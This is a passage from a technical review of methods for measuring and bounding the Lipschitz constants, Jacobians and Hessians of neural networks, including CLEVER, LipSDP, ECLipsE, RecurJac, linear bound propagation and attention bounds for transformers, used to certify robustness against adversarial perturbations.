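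They measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, averaged over test images. On all four datasets, networks with smaller norms tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. They show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Training on correct rather than random labels, augmenting the data, using ReLU activations and training on small batches were each associated with a smaller gap and a smaller norm. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the work to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity to random perturbations predicts the test loss even before training.

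Novak and colleagues point out that these results concern average sensitivity and ordinary test images, so they are not evidence about adversarial examples. The norm also did not reliably indicate whether an individual image was classified correctly. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This happens because softmax probabilities barely change when a network is very confident, even if it is wrong.

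### The Fisher-information metric

Zhang and colleagues propose a worst-case measure that also uses the probabilities. If p is the vector of class probabilities at x, and J is the Jacobian of the raw scores, the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input is

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

For a small perturbation δ, half of δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the change, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The spectral norm of F therefore measures how sensitive the probabilities are in the direction that alters them most. It is at most 2‖J‖² times the largest value of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the classes. The theorem in the main text omits the factor of 2, but the appendix includes it. The example network shows that the factor is needed. At the origin, both probabilities are 1/2 and ‖J‖ is 2, so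 the bound without the factor would be 1, but the norm of F is 2.

Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between their metric and vulnerability to attack, and they use the metric to rank networks. They tested three convolutional architectures and one vision transformer (ViT-B-16) on CIFAR-10, all trained to resist the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. They summarised the metric over 500 images as the mean norm of F and as the mean of the norm's reciprocal, then compared both with the success rates of CW and another attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

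| Network | Mean norm of F (lower = more robust) | Mean reciprocal (higher = more robust) | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The mean norm rates ViT-B-16 as more robust than ResNet18, but both attacks succeeded more often on ViT-B-16. The mean reciprocal ranks the four networks in the same order as the CW results, though a random order would do so one time in 24. It does not match the PGD order. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against a different attack, which is an odd reason to exclude them when the metric is promoted as independent of the attack.

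The two summaries conflict more clearly when ResNet18 is compared across datasets. The mean norm was 5.95 on medical images, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, which suggests the medical classifier is the least robust. But the CW attack succeeded least often on medical images, at 37%, compared with 95% on ImageNet and 62% on CIFAR-100. The medical classifier is the most robust of the three by the mean reciprocal, which again matches the CW results.

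More seriously, the metric mixes sensitivity with confidence. In the example at (0.5, 0.5), the norm of F is 0.207. Multiplying V by 10 doesn't move the decision boundary, but it makes the network so confident that the norm falls to 0.000034. By this metric the network is now about 6,000 times less sensitive, although exactly the same perturbations change its prediction. The reciprocal rises from 4.8 to about 29,000, so a few images that a network classifies very confidently can dominate the mean of the reciprocal. This is a likely reason VGG16's value is so large.

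The metric can show how quickly the predicted probabilities change at an input, but these experiments don't establish that it ranks networks by robustness. On ResNet18, computing it also took 2.8 times as long as running the CW attack.

### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate requires G(R), the largest gradient length of the margin within a distance R of x. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced CLEVER, a score based on an estimate of G(R) from gradients at random points in this ball. The method samples the points in batches, keeps the largest gradient length in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests this distribution because it has a finite upper end. The fitted upper end is the estimate of G(R), and the score is m divided by this estimate, or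 R if that is smaller. In one ImageNet experiment, Weng and colleagues used 200 batches of 1,024 points, which required 204,800 gradients for each image and rival class.

Random points in many dimensions rarely land where the gradient is largest. Suppose the example network had 782 extra inputs with zero weights, for a total of 784. The ball of radius 1 around x would still cross the decision boundary, where the gradient length is 2.83. But a typical random point in the ball is only about 0.036 closer to or farther from the boundary than x, and the closest of 204,800 points is only about 0.16 closer. The largest sampled gradient length would be about 1.64, which gives a radius of 0.93, well above the true distance to the boundary of 0.707. The fitted distribution can extrapolate past the largest sample, but none of the samples it is fitted to come from the steep part of the ball.

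*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that the estimate can fail completely. Its counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary vulnerable network, rounding each pixel value in steps of 1/255. The rounding hardly changes the image, so the network remains about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the same result as for a constant network. CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance that any sample lands on one arbitrarily small.

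He added that the same thing can happen by accident, when a unit saturates and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The CLEVER score doesn't show when this has happened, so a user with a good score cannot know whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. He cautioned that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who can inspect their own network. A designer who knows about the staircase can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, since its output is close to its input. They tried this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet images. The average CLEVER score, with the network's second-ranked class as the target, was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 when they cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3. Masking the gradients no longer raised the score, and both values stayed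 below 0.206, the average distance at which the CW attack succeeded. They also argued that CLEVER avoids saturation because it uses the network's raw class scores instead of the softmax probabilities.

The reply handles a staircase that the user knows about, which Goodfellow had already acknowledged might be fixable. It does not address failures that go unnoticed. Using the network's raw output scores avoids saturation in the softmax but not in hidden units, such as the example's tanh unit at (5, 5). Replacing the staircase's gradient also makes the measured gradients those of a different function, so the theorem behind CLEVER no longer applies to the network in use. Checking that the CLEVER score is below the attack distance is useful, but a closer adversarial example that the attack missed could still exist.

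### Reporting a point measurement

A completed power iteration gives the greatest rate of change at x, which should be reported along with the output it refers to. If the iteration may have stopped before converging, the result is a lower bound on that rate. Either way, the result is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any region around x, because over a short enough step the output can change at nearly the rate measured at x. Taking the largest result from many inputs in the region gives a better lower bound.

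This makes point measurements a good check on software that computes region bounds. If the software reports an upper limit of 1.9 for a region around (0.5, 0.5) in the example, that limit is wrong, because the third power-iteration estimate is 1.9992. If it reports 2.5, the true constant lies between 1.9992 and 2.5, so the upper limit is at most about 25% too high.

A random-projection estimate can be above or below the true norm, so it should be reported with a standard error. The margin divided by the length of its gradient can also overstate or understate the distance to the decision boundary. A CLEVER score is an estimated radius, and interpreting it requires the sampling radius R and the number of samples. None of these numbers is a certified radius. Sampled gradients can provide one only with a proven curvature bound that limits how much the gradient can change between samples.

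## Bounding the Jacobian over a region

The methods for bounding the Jacobian over a whole region all start from the chain rule. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ,

J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁

where Dₖ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes in layer k. The weights are fixed, so only the slopes depend on x. Methods differ in what they assume about the slopes and in how much of the interaction between layers they keep.

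### The product of layer norms

The simplest method keeps no interaction at all. The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. If no slope exceeds 1 in absolute value, each Dₖ has norm at most 1, so for every x

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ × ⋯ × ‖W₁‖

This is the derivative form of Szegedy and colleagues' layer-by-layer bound. For the example network, it gives the exact constant of 2 in Euclidean length but is loose in largest-coordinate length. W and V both have a largest row sum of 2, so the bound is 4, even though the largest row sum of VDW never exceeds 2.

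If the activation's steepest slope is not 1, the bound must be multiplied by that slope once for each activation layer. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work used 1 for the sigmoid, whose steepest slope is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, correcting this makes the bound about a million times smaller.

The product bound is loose when one layer shrinks the directions that another stretches. For example, the matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) each have norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but their product is the identity, which has norm 1. Five such pairs in sequence still multiply to the identity, while the bound grows to 10 billion.

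Trained networks have the same problem. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, collect reports of product bounds that are too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. Stretching in different directions is only one cause. In another example they give, y = ReLU(1000x) is followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

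Part of the looseness is cheap to remove. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but it changes the product bound. For other activations this would change the function, but the bound still holds, because diagonal matrices commute. With one hidden layer and any positive diagonal matrix Λ,

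‖W₂DW₁‖ = ‖(W₂Λ) D (Λ⁻¹W₁)‖ ≤ ‖W₂Λ‖ × ‖Λ⁻¹W₁‖

so one can search for the Λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. In the diagonal example, Λ = diag(10, 0.1) turns both factors into the identity and the bound falls from 100 to 1. On a three-layer ReLU network for handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds this way.

For a convolutional layer, even the norm of a single layer takes some work. The layer slides a small kernel of weights over an image, and written out as a matrix it can be too large for a graphics card's memory. Power iteration avoids forming the matrix, but its cost grows with the image. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, bound the norm from the kernel alone. If the kernel K has height h and width w, and the layer moves it one pixel at a time,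 the layer's matrix T satisfies

‖K‖ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ √(hw) × ‖K‖

Here ‖K‖ is the tensor spectral norm, taken over complex unit vectors. For a 3 by 3 kernel, the upper bound is at most three times too large. Over 20 layers, though, these overestimates could multiply to a factor of about 3.5 billion.

Both methods can underestimate a layer's norm if stopped early, and a product of underestimates is no longer an upper bound. The iterative method for ‖K‖ may also settle on a local maximum. Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts, which reduce this risk but don't remove it.

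### Why not compute the constant exactly?

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network unless P equals NP. Each ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so a network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of slopes, and the constant depends on which of these patterns inputs can produce. Luo and colleagues report a proof by Jordan and Dimakis (2020) that the constant is hard even to approximate.

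Exact methods work only for very small networks, and larger ones need a method that computes an upper bound. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, ran one exact method, Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP, on networks with 16 inputs. With 32 units per hidden layer, it found the exact local constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64 units, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound at that point, 102.6, was three times the product bound.

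### Loop transformation

The product bound would hold even for activations whose slopes range from −1 to 1. The slopes of ReLU, tanh and sigmoid are never negative, and using this fact gives smaller bounds. The cheapest way is a loop transformation, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced as LipLT in their 2023 paper on margins. It splits the activation φ into a linear part and a remainder:

φ(z) = z/2 + ψ(z)

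If φ has slopes between 0 and 1, ψ has slopes between −1/2 and 1/2. A network with one hidden layer becomes the sum of ½W₂W₁x and W₂ψ(W₁x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so it captures any cancellation between them. For the diagonal example, now with a ReLU or tanh between its two layers, the bound is 50.5 instead of 100.

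For deeper networks the same split gives a recursion. If L₁ = ‖W₁‖ and L₂ is the bound above, then for three weight matrices

L₃ = ¼‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ¼‖W₃W₂‖L₁ + ½‖W₃‖L₂

The coefficients add up to 1, and each term is at most the product bound, so LipLT is never worse than the product bound. Expanding the recursion for Lₙ gives a sum that includes the product bound divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, so LipLT can improve on the product bound by at most a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 512 for ten weight matrices. That is a large possible improvement for a method that needs only the norms of n(n + 1)/2 matrix products, but it isn't enough to correct a bound that is off by a factor of 10²⁰.

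### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues published in 2019, uses the slope information separately for each hidden unit. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz and Δh be the resulting differences in a hidden unit's input and output. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, Δh has the same sign as Δz and is no larger, so

Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

For one hidden layer, LipSDP gives each unit i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest γ such that

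γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

for all Δx and Δh, where Δy is the change in the output. The right-hand side is never negative for the actual network, so the left-hand side isn't either, and √γ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Since Δz = W₁Δx and Δy = W₂Δh, the condition says that a certain symmetric matrix, built from the weights and multipliers, has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising γ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with reliable solvers.

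Kuang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a difference of two units that receive the same input, φ(3x) − φ(2x). If the slope of φ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz constant can be as large as 5. If the slope lies between 0 and 1, the two terms can't reinforce each other, and the constant is at most 3.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that one particular choice of multipliers reproduces the product bound. LipSDP minimises over all choices, so its result is never larger than the product bound. The LipSDP-Neuron version has a multiplier for every unit, while LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound.

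The matrix grows with the total number of units, which limits LipSDP to small networks. The required computation is polynomial in theory, as Syed and Hu state, although *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* describes it as exponential in depth. In Shi and colleagues' tests, LipSDP took 103 seconds with 64 units per layer and returned no result within 1,000 seconds with 128.

ECLipsE, from 2024, replaces the large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. A matrix M carries the information from the earlier layers forward. Its fastest version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver. Starting from M₁ = I, it computes for each hidden layer k

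λₖ = 1 / ‖Wₖ Mₖ⁻¹ Wₖᵀ‖

Mₖ₊₁ = 2λₖI − λₖ² Wₖ Mₖ⁻¹ Wₖᵀ

and after the last hidden layer the bound is the square root of ‖Wₙ Mₙ⁻¹ Wₙᵀ‖. Syed and Hu object that this λₖ takes no account of the layers still to come, so it is not optimal in general. They allow any numerator between 0 and 2 in place of the 1. They also derive a version, ECLipsE-GC, that gives every unit its own multiplier, computed from the row sums of Wₖ Mₖ⁻¹ Wₖᵀ instead of its norm.

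Worked by hand on the diagonal example, with an activation between the layers, the methods give:

| Method | Bound (true constant 1) |
|---|---|
| Product of norms | 100 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.7 |
| LipLT | 50.5 |
| ECLipsE-Fast with numerator 1.99 | 50.1 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 50.0 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 1 |
| Product of norms after rescaling | 1 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 |

Every method that treats the units separately finds the exact answer, and none of the others gets below 50. The example is extreme because its layers don't mix coordinates. On Kuang and colleagues' digit network, ECLipsE reached a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, while rescaling reached 21.94 in a ninth of the time. Rescaling therefore achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement on the product bound. Syed and Hu note that nobody can tell in advance which of the closed forms will be smallest for a given network, but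 all are valid and take little computation, so one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

All of these are global constants that ignore the biases, the values added to each unit's input. Biases determine whether units reach their steepest slopes at the same input or at different ones. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with one hidden layer of d units in which changing only the biases changes the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to d. A method that ignores biases has to return the largest value for all of these networks.

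*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, the 2025 successor, reintroduces the biases by working on a ball around one input. For each unit, it computes a Lipschitz constant for the map from the network's input to the unit's input. Multiplying this constant by the ball's radius limits how far the unit's input can move from its value at the centre. The resulting interval gives tighter limits on the unit's slope. The method uses these limits in the small problem for that layer, then moves on to the next layer.

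The largest networks in its tests have 70 layers or 120 units per layer. The original LipSDP could not finish within an hour on these, so the comparison uses a version that splits the network into ten-layer pieces and multiplies their constants. On one network of 60 layers with 120 units each, the local bound was more than 10⁹ times smaller than the bound from this version. That figure needs some discounting because it compares a local constant with a global one, on randomly generated networks with five inputs, and the largest gains came where the network was almost flat.

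A test with shrinking balls is more informative. On a random 30-layer network with 128 units per layer, the product bound is 3.07 × 10¹⁰ and the gradient norm at the centre is 0.0015. As the radius fell from 5 to 1/3,125, the bound from the most accurate version of the method fell almost to the gradient norm, with the sharpest drop at a radius of 1/25. The network uses leaky ReLUs, which have one constant slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. When the ball is too small for any unit to change sign within it, the network is linear there and the bound can be exact.

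### Interval bounds on the Jacobian's entries

Another family of methods bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, require an activation whose slopes lie between 0 and some constant, which covers ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find an interval that contains each hidden unit's input for every x in the region.
2. Turn it into an interval for the unit's slope.
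3. Multiply the slope intervals through the chain rule, from the last layer back to the first.

In the example network, the hidden units receive 1 and 0 at the input (0.5, 0.5). Each row of W has length √2, so over the ball of Euclidean radius 0.1 around this input, these values change by at most 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141. They therefore stay within [0.859, 1.141] and [−0.141, 0.141].

The slope of tanh is largest at zero and decreases on both sides. The first interval lies above zero, so its largest and smallest slopes are at its endpoints, and d₁ lies in [0.336, 0.516]. The second interval contains zero, where the slope is 1, and its smallest slope is at the ends, so d₂ lies in [0.980, 1].

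The tanh rule printed in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* is wrong in the second case, because it always takes the largest slope from the endpoint nearer zero. Here that would give a slope of 0.980 and a bound of 1.96 on the Jacobian norm, below the true norm of 2. The printed rule for the ELU activation is also wrong, because it treats the slope at negative inputs as constant. The paper's largest test networks use ELU, so anyone relying on the method should check how the released code computes these slopes.

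For the last step, multiplying out VDW gives a Jacobian with rows

(d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂) and (d₂ − d₁, −d₁ − d₂)

The sum d₁ + d₂ lies in [1.316, 1.516] and the difference d₁ − d₂ in [−0.664, −0.464], so the entries are at most 1.516 in absolute value on the diagonal and 0.664 off it. The matrix with these bounds as entries has spectral norm 2.18, which is a valid upper bound for the whole ball but 9% too high. No single input attains both entrywise bounds, because the diagonal bound is reached at d₁ = 0.516 and the off-diagonal bound at d₁ = 0.336.

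The same effect appears if one bounds the two rows of the Jacobian first and then subtracts them to bound the margin's gradient, whose first entry gets an upper limit of 1.052. Subtracting the rows of V first leaves 2d₁, whose upper limit of 1.032 is exact. A user who wants a certified radius should therefore add the subtraction to the network as a last layer and bound the result.

In a deep network these small losses multiply, and plain interval arithmetic quickly becomes useless. Fast-Lip, RecurJac's predecessor for ReLU networks, gave meaningful robustness bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers. RecurJac reduces the loss by using the signs of the terms that make up each Jacobian entry. Each term is the product of an entry of the later layers' Jacobian, a slope and a weight. If the interval for the later entry excludes zero, the term's sign is known. The largest possible sum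 then uses the upper slope limit for positive terms and the lower limit for negative ones. That unit's slope is now fixed, so RecurJac can merge it with the weights on either side and repeat the argument on a network with one layer fewer. For a network with L layers, this takes at most L times as much computation as Fast-Lip, and Zhang and colleagues report local constants up to 100 times smaller.

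### Linear bound propagation

An interval gives the range of a quantity but not how it depends on other quantities. Shi and colleagues keep some of that dependence by using linear functions as bounds. Their method treats the backward pass as a second network attached to the original one, then applies a neural network verification technique to the combination.

The difficult operation is multiplying a Jacobian entry j by the slope s of a ReLU that may be on or off. Suppose j lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and s between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic only bounds sj between −1.5 and 1.5. But sj is at most 0 when j is negative and at most j when j is positive, so the line (j + 1.5)/2 is an upper bound. By symmetry, (j − 1.5)/2 is a lower bound. The lines are 1.5 apart everywhere, half the width of the interval. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter, and that their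 method becomes RecurJac if it uses the interval bounds in this case.

Linear bounds pass easily through weight matrices, so the method carries them back through all the layers and computes numerical bounds only at the end. If time allows, it then applies branch and bound. It picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, bounds the "on" and "off" cases separately, keeps the larger bound, and moves on to the next such ReLU.

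The method bounds the Jacobian's largest row sum, so it suits largest-coordinate perturbations. These are the averages over 100 test images of handwritten digits:

| Method | Fully connected, 3 layers | Convolutional, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 3,257 (under 0.01 s) | 80,240 (under 0.01 s) |
| RecurJac | 1,091 (0.2 s) | 12,515 (115 s) |
| Linear bounds | 688 (5 s) | 5,473 (8 s) |
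| Linear bounds with branch and bound | 397 (52 s) | 5,459 (60 s) |

Branch and bound nearly halved the bound for the fully connected network but barely reduced it for the convolutional one, presumably because that network has too many uncertain units for a minute of splitting to help much. RecurJac was slow on the convolutional network because its software required converting the convolutions into dense layers.

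The advantage grows with network size. The largest network Shi and colleagues tested has six layers and classifies images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For this network, the product bound was 87 million, RecurJac's relaxation gave 714,000, and the linear bounds gave 25,096, taking 137 seconds per image. The linear result is about 3,500 times tighter than the product bound but still loose for certification, since a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of 10/(2 × 25,096), or about 0.0002.

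### Transformers

Most of these methods assume fixed weight matrices with an activation applied to each unit separately. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also contain self-attention, which doesn't fit this form. Self-attention takes a sequence of vectors called tokens and uses three weight matrices to turn each token into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the layer computes the dot products of its query with all the keys, applies softmax to turn them into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

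Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A three-token case shows why. Let each token be a single number, with all weight matrices equal to 1, and let the tokens be 0, a and −a. The first token's query is 0, so all its dot products are 0 and it gives each token a weight of 1/3. If it moves slightly above 0, its dot products with a and −a change in opposite directions at rate a. Weight then shifts from −a to a, and since these values lie 2a apart, the output moves by an amount that grows with a². The exact rate is

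(1 + 2a²)/3

which is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. No finite constant covers every a.

A bound is possible if the tokens have limited size. Transformers usually ensure this with layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size before attention. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives a bound for such inputs. It measures a change to the sequence by the change in the most affected token, because averaging the values can never increase this measure. Averaging can increase the Euclidean length of the whole sequence, so bounds based on that length can grow with the number of tokens.

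Let d be the token width, dₕ the width of each attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel), and B the largest root-mean-square size of a token. With Q, K, V for a head's query, key and value matrices and O for the output matrix, the bound is

‖O‖ × (sum over heads of ‖V‖ + (2dB²/√dₕ) ‖Q‖‖K‖‖V‖)

The first term covers changes in the values while the attention weights stay fixed. The second covers changes in the attention weights and contains the B² expected from the three-token example.

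That second term depends on how sensitive softmax is. If softmax produces the weights p, its Jacobian is

diag(p) − ppᵀ

because raising one score increases its own weight at rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers each other weight at rate pᵢpⱼ. The spectral norm of this matrix lies between the second-largest weight and the largest. It reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally. It is 0 when one token has all the weight, and only 1/L when L tokens have equal weights.

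So a bound that uses the attention weights at the actual input can be much smaller than one that assumes the worst case. Yudin and colleagues (2025) used a refined expression for the softmax Jacobian's spectral norm to derive a local bound of this kind for self-attention. They also proposed a training penalty, JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization), and reported that it made transformers more robust and lowered their local Lipschitz constants. The norm is small both when attention is very concentrated and when it is very spread out, so a low penalty could mean either.

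Emadi's main result, from February 2026, is an exact formula for a different norm of the same matrix. It measures the change in the scores by the largest single change and the change in the weights by the sum of absolute changes. The norm is then

θ(p) = 4 × max over sets S of p(S)(1 − p(S))

where p(S) is the total weight on the tokens in S. If softmax divides the scores by a temperature τ, the norm is θ(p)/τ. The proof is short. The worst perturbation raises the scores in some set S by a small ε and lowers all the others by ε. The weights in S then grow by a total of 2εp(S)(1 − p(S)), the rest shrink by the same amount, and the sum of absolute changes is 4εp(S)(1 − p(S)).

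This norm is close to 1 whenever some set of tokens holds about half of the weight. Equal weights on 1,000 tokens give θ = 1, although the spectral norm is 0.001. These results are compatible because the two norms measure size differently. Changing all 1,000 scores by ε is a perturbation of size ε in the maximum norm and about 32ε in the Euclidean norm. θ is small only when a single token dominates. For example, a weight of 0.9 on one token gives θ = 0.36.

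Emadi measured this early in the training of three language models with 774 million parameters. The largest weight in an attention row rose, on average, from 0.010 to 0.174, so attention became much more concentrated. Yet in every layer sampled, the median of a proven lower limit on θ stayed close to 1. Replacing θ by 1 therefore loosens the bound only slightly for at least half of the attention rows in these models. Concentration noticeably lowered the sensitivity only in a minority of rows, where one token held most of the weight.

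The bound for the full attention layer is much looser than the softmax formula inside it. In the three-token example with a = 10, the local version of the bound, which uses the actual θ of 8/9, gives 179, while the true value in the same measure is 67.7. The GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters has a width of 1,280 and 20 heads of width 64. If every weight matrix had spectral norm 1 and every token had size at most 1, the bound for one attention layer of these dimensions would be 20 × (1 + 320) = 6,420.

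Layer normalisation divides by the spread of a token's entries, so it is very sensitive to changes in tokens whose entries are nearly equal. With the usual 10⁻⁵ in the denominator to avoid division by zero, its Lipschitz bound is 316, which is a further factor in the total. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, which adds 1 to the bound. The total for one attention step is about 2 million, and multiplying 36 such steps gives about 10²²⁷. Bounds of this kind can help in comparing designs or limiting one layer at a time, but they cannot certify the output of a whole language model.

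### Choosing a method

Network size rules out most options. After that, the choice depends on the activation and on how one measures perturbations.

| Network | Activation | Perturbations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred hidden units | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | Euclidean | LipSDP-Neuron |
| Up to about 70 layers of 100 units | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | Euclidean | ECLipsE for a global constant, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* for a ball |
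| Small and fully connected | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | Any p-norm, small ball | RecurJac |
| Convolutional, up to about six layers | ReLU | Largest-coordinate, small ball | Linear bound propagation |
| Larger, without attention | Any with a known steepest slope | Euclidean | Product of norms with rescaling, or LipLT |
| Transformer | Softmax attention | Largest change to a token | Emadi's bound, one layer at a time |

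The activation matters most when its slopes fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GELU, common in transformers, has slopes from about −0.13 to 1.13. RecurJac's assumptions exclude GELU, LipSDP's inequality has to use the wider range, and the product bound has to include an extra factor of 1.13 per layer. Sine activations have slopes from −1 to 1, so they don't provide the sign information that LipSDP relies on.

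Converting a Euclidean bound to largest-coordinate length multiplies it by √d, which can cancel a better method's advantage. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, this factor was already 4 with only 16 inputs, and LipSDP's converted bound was 21.5 on the network whose exact constant is 12.13.

A local method is worth the extra computation for a small ball, but in a large one the slope intervals widen to their full range and the method loses its advantage. If even the best method for a given network gives a bound in the millions, more computing time is unlikely to make the bound useful, and the practical alternative is to train a network whose layers have small norms from the start.

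## Bounding the Hessian

The second-order radius depends on K, an upper limit on how fast the margin's gradient can change. In the example network, K follows directly from the largest second derivative of tanh. In a deeper network, each hidden layer adds its own curvature and rescales the curvature from earlier layers, so a bound has to account for both.

### The Hessian of a layered network

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, write the Hessian of a score as a sum over the hidden layers. Their derivation starts with one hidden unit, whose input is z(x) and whose output is σ(z(x)). Differentiating the output twice with respect to x gives

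σ''(z) ∇z ∇zᵀ + σ'(z) ∇²z

The first term is curvature that the unit itself creates, along the direction in which its input changes fastest. The second is curvature from earlier layers, multiplied by the unit's slope. In the first hidden layer the second term is zero, because z is a linear function of x. Applying the formula repeatedly, from the last hidden layer back to the first, leaves one contribution from each hidden unit:

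∇²(score) = Σₖ Bₖᵀ diag(Fₖ ⊙ σ''(zₖ)) Bₖ

Here zₖ is the vector of inputs to the units in hidden layer k, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Bₖ is the Jacobian of zₖ with respect to x, which measures how strongly the network's input affects each unit's input. Fₖ is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's outputs, which measures how strongly each unit's output affects the score. A unit contributes curvature only if its input changes with x, its activation function has a nonzero second derivative at that point, and its output affects the score.

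The example has one hidden layer, so B is W. For the margin, F is (2, 0), the first row of V minus the second, so the second hidden unit does not affect the margin. At (0.5, 0.5), the first unit's input is 1, and the second derivative of tanh at 1 is −0.640. The margin's Hessian is therefore −1.279 times a matrix of ones, and its spectral norm is 2.559.

### A global bound from the weights

To get a bound that holds for every x, Singla and Feizi replace each part of the formula by its worst case. The norm of Bᵀ diag(c) B is at most ‖B‖² times the largest absolute entry of c. For an activation whose first and second derivatives never exceed s₁ and s₂ in absolute value, this leads to

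‖∇²(score)‖ ≤ s₂ × Σₖ rₖ² qₖ

The number rₖ is the product bound on ‖Bₖ‖. It starts at r₁ = ‖W₁‖, and each further layer multiplies it by s₁‖Wₖ‖. The number qₖ bounds the entries of Fₖ. For each unit in layer k, one multiplies the absolute weights and the slope limits s₁ along each path from the unit to the score, then adds up these products over all paths. The largest total for any unit is qₖ. To bound a margin, one replaces the single row of the last weight matrix with the difference between two rows.

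| Activation | Steepest slope s₁ | Largest second derivative s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0.770 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.0962 |
| Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ) | 1 | 0.25 |

The second derivative of tanh is −2t(1 − t²), where t = tanh(z). Its absolute value is largest at t = ±1/√3, where it equals 4/(3√3).

In the example, r₁² and q₁ are both 2, so the bound is 0.770 × 2 × 2 = 3.079. The bound is exact because only one hidden unit affects the margin, and inputs with x₁ + x₂ = 0.658 put that unit at its point of greatest curvature.

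### A certificate from convex duality

Singla and Feizi do not insert K into the closed formula for the second-order radius. They look for the nearest boundary point directly, by minimising ½‖y − x‖² over all inputs y with margin 0. This is hard because the boundary can have any shape. The dual problem drops the restriction to the boundary and adds a price η for each unit of margin:

d(η) = minimum over all y of ½‖y − x‖² + η × margin(y)

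At a boundary point the margin is zero, so the expression equals half the squared distance from x. Its minimum over all y, d(η), cannot be larger than that, so √(2d(η)) is a certified radius for every η. The bound on the Hessian makes this minimum computable. The expression's Hessian is I + η∇²(margin). If the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian lie between −K and K and η is between 0 and 1/K, this sum has no negative eigenvalues, so the expression is convex and a local search finds its global minimum. An outer search finds the η that gives the largest radius.

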